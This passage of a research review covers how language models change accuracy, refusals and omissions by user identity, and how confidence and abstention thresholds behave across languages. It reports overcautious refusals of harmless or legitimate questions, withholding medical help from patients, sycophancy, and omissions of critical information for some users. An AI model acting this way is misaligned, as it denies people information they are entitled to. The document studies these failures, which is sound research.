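| Llama 3.2 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 39.9 | −17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 | −9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 | −7% |

Only the oldest Claude model showed the 55% loss. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its score fell from 88% to 60% with unrelated users, while the other five models lost at most about 1 point.

Refusals account for many of the lost correct answers. Claude 3 Sonnet's score of 18% on PubMedQA suggests that it often declined or hedged, since picking among yes, no and maybe at random would score about 33%. The researchers also examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description of the user changed whether the reply was right. In 868 of them the model replied that it lacked the knowledge, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. When a user described as a skilled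 safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model declined to help with illegal activities. In 35 cases the model treated the description as being about itself, and in one of these it replied that, as an orthodontist, it couldn't answer a question about rivers.

Akpinar and colleagues tried to keep irrelevant descriptions of the user from affecting accuracy by telling the models to act as objective question-answering assistants. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, such a description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22% without the instruction and by 0.3% with it. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy still fell by 58% with the instruction.

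### Different facts for different people

Two users can get different facts without either getting a false one. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as gun control and the trade deficit. They repeated each request for 100 invented Americans whose ages, jobs and other details matched the US population. Software then converted each reply into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

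similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The formula multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The models averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4.

Banyas and colleagues say that their similarity score doesn't verify truth. A model that told all 100 people the same falsehood in the same words would score 1, and one that gave each of them five different true facts would score lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 who asked about border security simpler replies with analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card. That comparison lowers the score but isn't an error.

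Models also vary their replies to the same person, so the researchers asked each model the same question 100 times for a single user. Replies from 20 of the 25 models varied more between users than across these repeats, as measured by cosine similarity. When the researchers compared only the names of people, organisations and places, 14 models did, about as many as expected by chance. This control used one user and one topic, genetically modified food, on which replies were slightly more consistent than average. The models probably do adjust their emphasis to the user, but the study gives no evidence on whether some users get more false statements than others.

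### Names, stated identity and chat history

Few people describe their schooling before asking a science question. A chatbot is more likely to have their name or earlier messages. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such cues give the same result as a direct statement of identity. It covered seven models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini, and varied the user's age, gender, and race or ethnicity.

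Eight tasks and three traits gave 24 combinations in which each kind of cue could produce a statistically significant difference between groups. Stating the trait in the user's message did so in 20. Real chat histories, which never mentioned the trait outright, did so in 9, and a name in the system prompt (the instructions a model gets before the conversation) did so in only 1. Another kind of cue produced exactly the same significant differences between groups as the chat histories in only two of those nine combinations.

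Most of the tasks asked for advice or opinions and have no right answer. The best test of factual accuracy used 500 true and false medical claims, and 6 of the 18 combinations of cue and trait produced significant differences on it. Depending on the cue, accuracy could be more than 5 points lower for non-binary users than for men. The researchers used only five chat histories per group and didn't control their topics, so a difference between two groups' histories could come from the topics.

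The biographies used by Poole-Dayan and colleagues also state the user's traits directly in the message, the kind of cue that had the most effect here. Their results may therefore overstate the effect when a model has to infer the same traits from a name or ordinary messages.

### Dialect, non-native English and typing errors

Users can withhold biographical details more easily than they can hide their writing style. Weeber and colleagues report that a parallel study by Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found stronger effects from dialect and stated identity than from names or chat histories. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models made harsher decisions about people whose words were in African American English. Both findings are evidence that models respond to dialect, but neither shows that they make more factual errors when answering people who use it.

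Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) ran the largest test of non-native English in *Lost in Translation*. They took real requests that Chinese-speaking users had written in Chinese and had a model translate each one into English at different levels of fluency. Each translation had separate levels, from 1 to 4, for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models.

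Weak organisation or vocabulary in a request led to the same weakness in the reply, but the models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes. Each extra point on one dimension of fluency raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so going from the lowest level to the highest would add 0.12 to 0.42 points.

These requests were for essays, edits, translations and stories, so the scores measure the quality of the writing, not its accuracy. Some of the loss may also come from missing information, since a poorly developed request gives a model less to work with. People who checked 100 of the translations gave them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. The test used machine-made imitations of non-native English, which may differ from how Chinese speakers write.

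Medical questions give a more direct test of whether writing style changes the information a person gets. In *The Medium Is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, extra spaces, and hesitant or dramatic language to patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. The four models they tested became more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. Such advice can be dangerous even if it contains no false medical claims.

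Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They wrote 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial versions, and with or without the vocabulary of someone who knows medicine. They also varied the opening phrases, which brought the total to 4,320 prompts.

The five models almost never avoided a question. Two medically trained reviewers checked a random sample of 230 replies and found no factual errors, so the true error rate is unlikely to be much above 1%, though that is an average over five models and many kinds of prompt. But replies to less medically literate wording left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. This resembles the incomplete voting advice in Spanish that de la Fuente and colleagues found.

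A simple answer can still be complete. Xu and colleagues marked replies down only for missing content, such as a warning sign or a time limit, and not for plain language. When they told the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone and change only the wording, most models left out less.

### Invented text in transcripts of speech

These studies all use written prompts, and many of their users are invented. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran recordings of real speakers through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, and looked for words in the transcripts that nobody had said. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

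About 1% of the transcripts contained an invented phrase or sentence, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example by adding violence or a false claim of authority. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia and in recordings with longer pauses. Long pauses are typical of aphasia, so they may have caused the model to invent text for these speakers.

Whisper is a transcription model, and the researchers tested it in 2023, so the rate is weak evidence about chatbots or current speech software. But the case shows that hallucination rates can differ between groups even when the model infers nothing about the speaker. The gap also affects people who may find it especially hard to correct a wrong transcript. A chatbot working from such a transcript could accurately answer a question the user never asked.

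### Refusals and omissions in newer models

Refusals of harmless questions have become rare for most users. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) posed as eight kinds of user, who differed in age, gender and immigrant status, and asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice. Neither model refused anyone, although GPT-4 hedged more with younger men. The same version of GPT-4 also almost never refused in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test.

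Models still answer riskier questions differently depending on who seems to be asking. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests models on medical scenarios in which caution could itself cause harm, and presents 22 of them both as a patient and as a doctor. In one, a patient has ten days left of a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and no doctor will renew the prescription for six weeks. Claude Opus refused in all five graded replies to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned about stopping abruptly and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist presented the case, it gave a schedule all five times.

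Gringras scored missing help from 0 (none missing) to 4 (complete refusal to engage). The five models with usable results scored 0.38 points worse on average with patients than with doctors, or 0.22 according to a second grading model. In the audited scenarios, the models were 13 percentage points less likely to give patients necessary information when it conflicted with their safety training, but showed no significant difference for other information.

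The difference can't be attributed to the user's profession alone, because the two versions of each scenario also differed in wording, in at least one clinical detail and in whether a doctor was already involved, which may justify a different answer. Gringras also kept only scenarios that had triggered caution in at least four models during early tests, so the gap isn't an estimate for medical questions in general.

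Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, made a cleaner comparison on five inexpensive recent models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model received 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety, along with a few facts it supposedly remembered about the user. Cahyono then added one line saying that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia.

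Without the extra line, between 4% and 16% of replies left out something critical to the decision. Adding the line increased these omissions most for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the second-language user, by 8 points (95% interval 1 to 15). For the user with dyslexia, omissions rose by 7 points with Gemini and 4 points with GPT-6 Luna. In the other 17 combinations of model and trait, the increase was 5 points or less and could be due to chance.

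Adding a remembered preference for short, simple answers had a much larger effect, raising omissions for every model, by between 7 and 47 points. If people in some groups ask for simple answers more often and a chatbot stores that request, it could therefore serve those groups worse without reacting to their identity. Cahyono's test covers only omissions, so it doesn't show whether the same cues make these models state more falsehoods.

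### Competing explanations

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to say what a user wants to hear, could make a model repeat the misconceptions it expects a less educated user to hold. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on human ratings, because raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. Consistent with this, GPT-4 and Llama lost more accuracy for less educated users on the TruthfulQA questions designed to trap models than on the rest. But Claude's accuracy fell most on ordinary science questions, where few people share a particular misconception, and Llama did better on TruthfulQA with the four biographies in the table. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA also fell by about half for both credulous and sceptical users, which is hard to explain by sycophancy.

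Learned stereotypes explain Claude's results better. Training text may associate poor schooling or certain countries with ignorance, and a model could adjust its answers to match. That would explain the mocking replies, and why education and nationality together worsened answers far more than either alone. It doesn't explain why Llama did so badly for an educated American. If stereotypes were the cause, experts should also get better answers, but Cahyono found no benefit from telling models that the user worked in the relevant profession.

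Safety training can make a model withhold information from people it classes as at risk or dangerous. This is the best explanation for the refusal to tell a safecracker about a parliament, and for the missing medical advice in Gringras's study, where the gap appeared only for information that conflicted with safety training. It may also explain why Claude avoided nuclear power with Iranian users, although Claude would then have distrusted them because of a stereotype. Safety training can't explain Llama's wrong answers.

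The simplest possibility is that any irrelevant text distracts a model. Llama's results and the losses with random users in Akpinar and colleagues' study both suggest this. Cahyono tested it directly by adding three irrelevant lines to the model's memory. The share of Gemini's replies with omissions rose from 16% to 28%, a bigger increase than any of the four personal traits caused. The comparison is imperfect because each trait took only one line, but Gemini's 8-point increase for the second-language user may have nothing to do with language.

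Distraction doesn't fully explain these changes either. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how models' stated reasoning changed when given stored facts about users, such as age or disability, and when given added text with no real content. The facts changed the reasoning more in all four models tested. The questions had no single right answer, so the study doesn't show that the reasoning got worse. In Cahyono's test, DeepSeek's reasoning also referred openly to the user. When its memory described an anxious person who was bad with numbers, 78% of its reasoning traces included a decision to leave something out for that person's sake, compared with 1% without the description.

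### Controls that would separate the explanations

Comparing a biography with no biography can't separate these causes, because the two prompts differ in length, relevance and identity. A better experiment would put several kinds of text before the same questions and count wrong answers and refusals separately. The results below are invented and are given per 100 questions.

| Text before the question | Right | Wrong | Refused |
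|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 4 | 1 |
| A weather report of the same length | 91 | 8 | 1 |
| Biography of an educated user | 91 | 8 | 1 |
| The same biography with less education | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| The less educated biography, but about the user's neighbour | 90 | 9 | 1 |

Adding the weather report reduces the number of right answers by 4, which is the effect of distraction. The educated user's biography reduces it by no more than that, so personal details do no extra harm in themselves. Changing only the education in the biography removes another 11 right answers, of which 7 become refusals and 4 become wrong answers. Ten of those 11 are right again when the biography describes a neighbour instead of the user, although the prompt contains almost the same words. In this example, the model's answers depend on who is asking and not just on the mention of poor schooling.

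If safety training caused the 7 refusals, they should cluster on sensitive topics such as drugs and weapons. If they are just as common on harmless topics such as rivers, the model is more likely treating the user as unable to understand the answer.

The 4 extra wrong answers could come from sycophancy or from a stereotype. If the cause is sycophancy, the model should choose popular misconceptions in particular, and do so less when the user adds, "I want the correct answer even if it surprises me." If the cause is a stereotype that leads the model to put less effort into answering a user it assumes is less able, errors should appear on all kinds of questions, whatever the user asks for. Both causes can also operate together, because a sycophantic model has to guess what the user believes and may base that guess on a stereotype.

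Each row would need dozens of biographies, written by different people, to separate the effect of education from the effect of one biography's wording. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, results for the less educated Iranian users differed from one another by up to 11 points, as much as the whole effect of education in this example.

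## Confidence and abstention across languages

A system can avoid some false answers by abstaining when its confidence is low, but this helps only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. In low-resource languages, that tendency is often weak. In November 2026, Grimbly reported that seven open models could answer only 7.6% of the questions on an exam in African languages without exceeding their English error rates. Developers can correct the confidence figures fairly easily, but the usual corrections don't help a system choose which answers to withhold.

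Most systems use a threshold to decide when to abstain. The system gives each draft answer a confidence score from 0 to 1 and shows the answer if the score meets the threshold, say 0.9. Otherwise it declines to answer or passes the question to a person.

### Three sources of confidence

Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software can use these probabilities as a measure of confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the software takes the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to add up to 1. If the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.45, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02, the total is 0.60, so the confidence in A is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Free-text answers are harder to score because they have many tokens, and there are several ways to combine the probabilities. Users also can't see these probabilities in many commercial models.

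Stated confidence is easier to get, because a developer only has to ask for it in the prompt. The model may give a number, such as 80%, or a hedging word, such as "probably". But it generates either one the way it generates any other text, so the stated confidence may not match the underlying probabilities.

A system can also ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness, and measure how often the replies agree. If seven out of ten replies name the same city, the confidence is 0.7. Ten replies take about ten times as much compute as one, and a wrong answer that the model repeats every time gets a confidence of 1.

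### Calibration, ranking and coverage

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from matching accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, with more weight on larger bins:

ECE = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n*<sub>*b*</sub>/*n*) × |accuracy<sub>*b*</sub> − confidence<sub>*b*</sub>|

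Here *n*<sub>*b*</sub> is the number of answers in bin *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose 60 answers have an average confidence of 90% but are right 75% of the time, and another 40 have an average confidence of 60% and are right 55% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones:

AUROC = P(*c*<sub>right</sub> > *c*<sub>wrong</sub>) + ½ P(*c*<sub>right</sub> = *c*<sub>wrong</sub>)

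The two *c*s are the confidence scores of a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer, its ECE is 0 but its AUROC is 0.5, and no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Beyond the Final Layer*, which tested Llama 3 on a translated exam. The model looked better calibrated in Yorùbá than in French, with an ECE of 8% against 14%, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.58 against 0.71. It got 27% of the four-option Yorùbá questions right, barely better than guessing, so it could get a good ECE just by having low confidence in every answer.

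For a threshold *t*, coverage and risk are:

coverage = (answers with confidence of at least *t*) / (all questions)

risk = (wrong answers with confidence of at least *t*) / (answers with confidence of at least *t*)

Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and it usually raises risk too.

### Stated confidence outside English

The confidence numbers that models state are often the least reliable of these signals. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared the signals on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages, including Hindi and Japanese. Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, hedging words and stated numbers. Every signal was better calibrated in English than in the other languages.

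Stated confidence can be especially poor in low-resource languages. Grimbly found an ECE of 56 points for stated confidence and 43 for token probability in African languages, compared with 23 for both in English. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that Aya-13B gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question in low-resource languages like Tamil and Nepali. A threshold applied to such scores either accepts or rejects nearly every answer.

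Readers may also interpret hedging words differently. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers with different degrees of certainty, then asked native speakers to rate, as a percentage, how confident each answer sounded. On average, Italian speakers gave a range of 47% to 69% and Japanese speakers a range of 34% to 60%. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence than most others into the most doubtful phrases, so they might trust uncertain answers too much. However, some of the difference may come from GPT-5 mini's wording, because each language had its own phrases, and each language had only seven to ten annotators.

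A final answer can also leave out doubts that appeared earlier in the model's reasoning. In an example from *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), the reasoning on a Swahili question contained doubts about the wording and several possible interpretations, but the final response was confident and mentioned none of this.

### How many questions a model can answer at its English error rate

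Grimbly's measure of the practical cost of poor confidence is the coverage a model can reach without exceeding its English error rate:

coverage at English risk = max{*κ* : *r*(*κ*) ≤ *r*<sub>English</sub>}

Here *r*(*κ*) is the error rate when the model answers only the share *κ* of questions it is most confident about, and *r*<sub>English</sub> is its error rate when it answers every question in English.

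Suppose the English error rate is 20%, and a model gives six right answers and four wrong ones in another language. The table shows two possible rankings of those answers, from most to least confident, with the running error rate after each answer.

| Answers given | First ranking | Error rate | Second ranking | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0% | Wrong | 100% |
| 2 | Right | 0% | Right | 50% |
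| 3 | Right | 0% | Right | 33% |
| 4 | Right | 0% | Wrong | 50% |
| 5 | Wrong | 20% | Right | 40% |
| 6 | Right | 17% | Right | 33% |
| 7 | Wrong | 29% | Wrong | 43% |
| 8 | Wrong | 38% | Right | 38% |
| 9 | Right | 33% | Right | 33% |
| 10 | Wrong | 40% | Wrong | 40% |

With the first ranking, the model can answer six questions and gets one wrong. With the second, the error rate never falls to 20%, so the model can't answer any. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, but AUROC is 0.83 for the first ranking and 0.50 for the second.

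A perfect ranking would put all six right answers first and allow seven answers, with an error rate of 14%. In general, the ceiling on the share of questions answered is the model's accuracy in the language divided by its accuracy in English. Here that is 60%/80%, or 75%, which rounds down to seven out of ten questions.

Grimbly applied this measure to AfriMMLU, a set of 500 four-option exam questions that professionals translated from English into 16 African languages. The seven models had about 8 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families. With their answers ranked by token probability, they could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions at their English error rates (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised this to 50.8%. Lower accuracy and poor ranking therefore each account for about half of the loss.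 Swahili had the highest coverage, at about 20%, and most languages were below 10%.

These English error rates, from 18% for the best model to 45% for the worst, were far from safe, and a stricter limit would have reduced coverage further. Grimbly also chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right. A real system has to choose in advance and would probably do slightly worse.

Larger models in the test did not close the gap. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. The best models of 2026 are much more accurate in at least some of these languages. Claude Fable 5.2's score in Yorùbá on a similar exam is 98.5% of its English score, which would put its ceiling at about 98% of questions. How close it could get depends on how well its confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones,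 which the exam score doesn't measure.

### Weaker confidence or harder questions

The models' average AUROC on AfriMMLU was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Their confidence may be less informative in the African languages, or the questions may be harder for them in those languages. Even in English, confidence is worse at ranking hard questions, partly because much of a high AUROC can come from telling easy questions from hard ones.

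Suppose a model has one confidence level for every answer to an easy question and a lower one for every answer to a hard question.

| | Right | Wrong | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 95 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Hard questions | 30 | 70 | 0.5 |

Across all 200 questions, AUROC is 0.85, because most right answers are to easy questions and most wrong answers are to hard ones. On the hard questions alone, AUROC is 0.5, because every answer to them has the same score.

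Grimbly found the same effect by keeping only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the level of the African languages. The AUROC gap of 0.22 almost vanished. On the hardest tenth of the questions, English had an AUROC of 0.54, below the 0.60 for all the African-language questions. Removing correct English answers at random until accuracy matched left the gap unchanged, so the narrowing came from the choice of questions rather than the lower accuracy itself.

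The result shows that English confidence is also poor on questions that are hard for English models, but speakers of African languages may still get less useful confidence scores. A question that is easy for the model in English may be hard for it in Hausa, so a Hausa speaker can get confidence scores as unreliable as those an English speaker gets only on the hardest questions. Matching accuracy removes the easy English questions from the comparison, and with them much of English speakers' advantage.

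To keep those questions in, Grimbly also sorted the questions into ten groups by their difficulty in English, based on other models' errors, and compared the languages within each group. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the difficulty score and how he weighted the groups. But the questions in each group were still harder for the models in African languages. In the four easiest groups by one of the scores, accuracy was 46 to 56 points lower in African languages than in English. In groups where accuracy was about equal, confidence ranked answers about equally badly in both. The results therefore can't show whether the remaining gap comes from weaker confidence or from harder questions.

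The cause makes no difference to users, but it affects which remedy is likely to work for a developer. A better confidence score won't add the missing answers to the model.

### One threshold for every language

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a confidence threshold chosen in English is safe in other languages. They used 25 open decision models, which are language models trained to return a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. The models answered matching questions in 14 languages, including questions on general knowledge and reading.

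Accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points outside English, but confidence fell by only 1.8. The researchers then set each model's confidence threshold so that 95% of its accepted English answers were right, and applied the same threshold to the other languages.

| | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 6.4% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 8.7% |
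| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 9.4% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 10.0% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 7.4% |

In Tamil, 10% of accepted answers were wrong, compared with 5% in English, even though the system accepted fewer answers (80% of questions, compared with 85%). Average losses outside English were larger on knowledge questions, which are the closest to factual recall: accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3.

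The loss in Tamil also depended heavily on the base model. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6. A model's rank on an English leaderboard predicted the loss much less accurately than its base model did.

The true gaps may be larger, because a language model translated 21% of the non-English questions. On one reading test, the decision models got 98.8% right in English, 97.7% in the language model's translations and 94.1% in human translations of the same questions. Using only the language model's translations would have hidden about three-quarters of the gap.

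A shared threshold can also withhold right answers. In an October 2026 study, Yao and colleagues sent 1,000 digital-assistant requests in each of 51 languages to commercial decision services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, with a threshold of 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly recognised a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively. The system would therefore act on the English request and pass the other two to a person.

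When a service answered a request correctly in both English and another language, the English answer passed the confidence threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 points depending on the service. Gpt-6-luna's coverage was 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Its expected calibration error (ECE) in every language was within 1.8 points of the English figure, so calibration error alone would not show the difference. Lower confidence is partly justified where a model makes more errors, but English still led by 7 to 9 points after the researchers adjusted every language to the same share of correct answers.

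The two studies seem to disagree: Du and colleagues found too little caution outside English, while Yao and colleagues found too much. Differences between the tasks explain at least some of this. When Yao and colleagues tested services on sorting requests, the error rate among accepted answers was at most 8.2% in every language. When they had gpt-6-luna judge whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 29% in Urdu. An auditor therefore needs to report both coverage and risk for the task the system will do.

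### A separate threshold for each language

The simplest remedy is to set a confidence threshold for each language using questions with known answers. With 50 such questions per language, Du and colleagues raised accuracy among accepted answers outside English from about 92.5% to 93.7%. With 200, it reached 94.7%, close to the 95% target. However, average coverage, the share of questions whose answers were accepted, fell to 73%. Accepted answers in Tamil were about as reliable as those in English, but coverage in Tamil fell to 60%, compared with 85% in English.

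Small samples also make the threshold unreliable. Yao and colleagues used 83 labelled requests per language to find the lowest threshold with no more than 5% errors. On new requests, the error rate exceeded 5% in 47% of trials. This is expected, because the method picks a threshold that only just meets the target on the sample, and chance can easily make that threshold look better than it is.

A developer can require statistical evidence that the true error rate is at most 5%. For 90% confidence, at least 45 answers must pass the threshold with no errors among them, since 0.95<sup>45</sup> is just under 0.10. Any error raises the number needed. With 300 labels per language, Yao and colleagues could certify a threshold in 63% of trials for Microsoft's service and 55% for Perplexity's. For gpt-6-luna, 500 labels were enough in only 18% of trials. When no threshold passes, the system has to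 send every request to a person.

### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each confidence score with one closer to the actual chance that the answer is right. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a smooth rising curve to answers already marked right or wrong, then uses the curve to convert new scores. Grimbly fitted one curve per model and language, and expected calibration error (ECE) in the African languages fell from 43 points to about 5. But coverage, the share of test questions that could be answered while matching the English error rate, stayed at 7.5%.

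Coverage couldn't improve because a rising curve keeps answers in the same order. If three answers have scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, recalibration might change them to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. If only the first answer is wrong, any threshold that lets through the other two also lets it through.

Recalibration is still useful when several languages share a threshold, because a confidence of 0.9 then corresponds to roughly the same accuracy in each. It also gives users more accurate confidence figures. Du and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Choosing the constant with 500 labelled questions per language reduced ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English constant overcorrected, leaving the models 2.1 points underconfident in other languages.

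### Confidence from earlier layers

Changing how answers rank by confidence requires a different signal, which may be available inside the model. Zhou and colleagues tested eight model families in more than 100 languages. In English, calibration improved with each layer through the last. In most other languages, it was best a few layers before the last, perhaps because training mostly in English had adapted the final layers to English.

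Their method, LACE, applies the model's word-choosing step to each layer to get a probability for the model's final answer. For each language, it averages the probabilities from the layers that were better calibrated than the final layer on a set of questions with known answers. The table shows ECE and AUROC on a translated exam, averaged over languages. The last column adds isotonic regression, a form of recalibration that can give many answers the same score.

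| Model | Last layer | LACE | LACE with recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 22.4%, 0.64 | 6.0%, 0.73 | 3.1%, 0.69 |
| Aya | 24.4%, 0.68 | 11.4%, 0.68 | 3.5%, 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.5%, 0.65 | 6.1%, 0.79 | 2.8%, 0.79 |

LACE improved the ranking substantially for both Llama models but not for Aya, which was overconfident in every language. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside developers can't use it on most commercial models. It also requires identifying the language of each question and having labelled examples in that language, though occasionally misidentifying the language did little harm.

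The gains were less consistent when Llama 3 wrote its own answers. On short factual questions outside English, ECE fell only from 25.7% to 21.1%, and in English it rose from 15.5% to 18.2%. A developer could avoid the increase in English by continuing to use the last layer for that language.

A detector may not need labelled examples in every language. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a small detector on a model's internal activity in one language and found that it also worked in others, though it ranked answers less well in more distant languages.

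### Translating questions into English

Translation lets a system use a model in the language where its confidence is most reliable. Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to translate requests before sending them to the decision services. Among requests that a service got right in both languages, the English lead at the 0.9 threshold fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4. Gpt-6-luna's coverage in Swahili rose from 36% to 58%, almost the English level, but the error rate among accepted requests also rose, from 5.8% to 7.1%.

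Much of the inequality remained when each language had its own threshold, set to target a 5% error rate. English led in coverage by 17 to 19 points before translation and by 7 to 14 points after it. Khmer had the lowest coverage on all three services even after translation.

These requests were originally written in English, so translating them could recover the original wording. About 18% of the translations matched it exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. The improvement remained when those matches were excluded. Requests that native speakers wrote in five African languages also provide some evidence. Among those that the service got right in both versions, the machine translations passed the threshold 13 to 32 points more often, on average, than the originals.

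Translation helped less with the exam questions in Grimbly's study. Translating with NLLB-200, an older model, raised accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06, and closed about a quarter of the gap at equal English difficulty. A mistranslated name or technical term can make an exam question unanswerable, whereas recognising a request to play music needs only the gist.

### Asking the model to review its answer

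Feng and colleagues had models use feedback in several languages to decide whether to abstain. The method has three steps:

1. The model proposes an answer.
2. It reviews that answer in three languages related to the language of the question, with one paragraph of feedback in each.
3. It reads the feedback and decides whether the answer is true. If not, it abstains.

The researchers judged these decisions by abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which a model either answered correctly or abstained when its answer would have been wrong. On exam questions in seven low-resource South Asian languages, GPT-4 scored 67.8% with feedback in related languages, compared with 61.7% with feedback only in English and 62.1% with the best earlier method. The 9.2% relative gain over the earlier method is the largest they report. High-resource languages were still well ahead, at 78.5%.

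Abstain accuracy can make an unhelpful system look good. A model that knows only 30% of the answers would score 70% by abstaining every time. The method also takes five model calls per question instead of one. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gain may differ for current ones, which already do more checking in their reasoning.

Telling a model to look out for unanswerable questions takes less work, but it can cause unnecessary abstentions. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, most models rarely flagged unsolvable mathematics problems until the prompt warned about them. With the warning, a model adapted to French and another adapted to Greek each abstained most in the language it was adapted to, where it caught more unsolvable problems but also rejected more solvable ones. Adapting a model to a language may therefore make it more likely to abstain in that language without making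 it much better at recognizing when it should.

### Guarantees for each language

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a limit on how often a system will be wrong. Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, used it to sort news articles by topic in 16 languages spoken in Africa, with a target of 90%. It works as follows:

1. A classifier assigns each possible topic a probability. For each of *n* labelled articles, the system computes a score of 1 minus the probability of the correct topic.
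2. It sorts the scores and picks the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1) × 0.9⌉, counting from the smallest. With 99 articles, that is the 90th.
3. For a new article, it lists every topic with a probability of at least 1 minus the chosen score.
4. If the list contains exactly one topic, the system uses it. Otherwise the article goes to a person.

If the chosen score is 0.7, for example, the list includes every topic with a probability of at least 0.3. An article rated 0.6 for health and 0.35 for politics goes to a person, and one rated 0.8 for health gets that label automatically.

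The list contains the correct topic at least 90% of the time, provided that new articles are like the labelled ones. At most 10% of all articles can therefore get a wrong automatic label. The error rate can be higher among the articles that the system labels itself. If half of all articles go to a person, up to 20% of the automatic labels could be wrong.

The guarantee applies to the average across the mix of languages the developer uses to set the threshold. With one threshold for all languages, the lists contained the correct topic 90% of the time overall but only 77.5% of the time in Somali. Separate thresholds brought every language to between 89% and 91%. The accuracy of automatic Somali labels rose from 79.5% to 94.4%, but the share of Somali articles sent to a person also rose, from 9.5% to 43%. The share of Nigerian Pidgin articles sent to a person was under 8%.

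Vangala and Vangala recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per language, which most organisations could afford. But the examples must resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. On a separate set of tweets, thresholds set on the official development data missed the target in some languages on the official test data. In Moroccan Arabic, the lists contained the correct label only 80% of the time.

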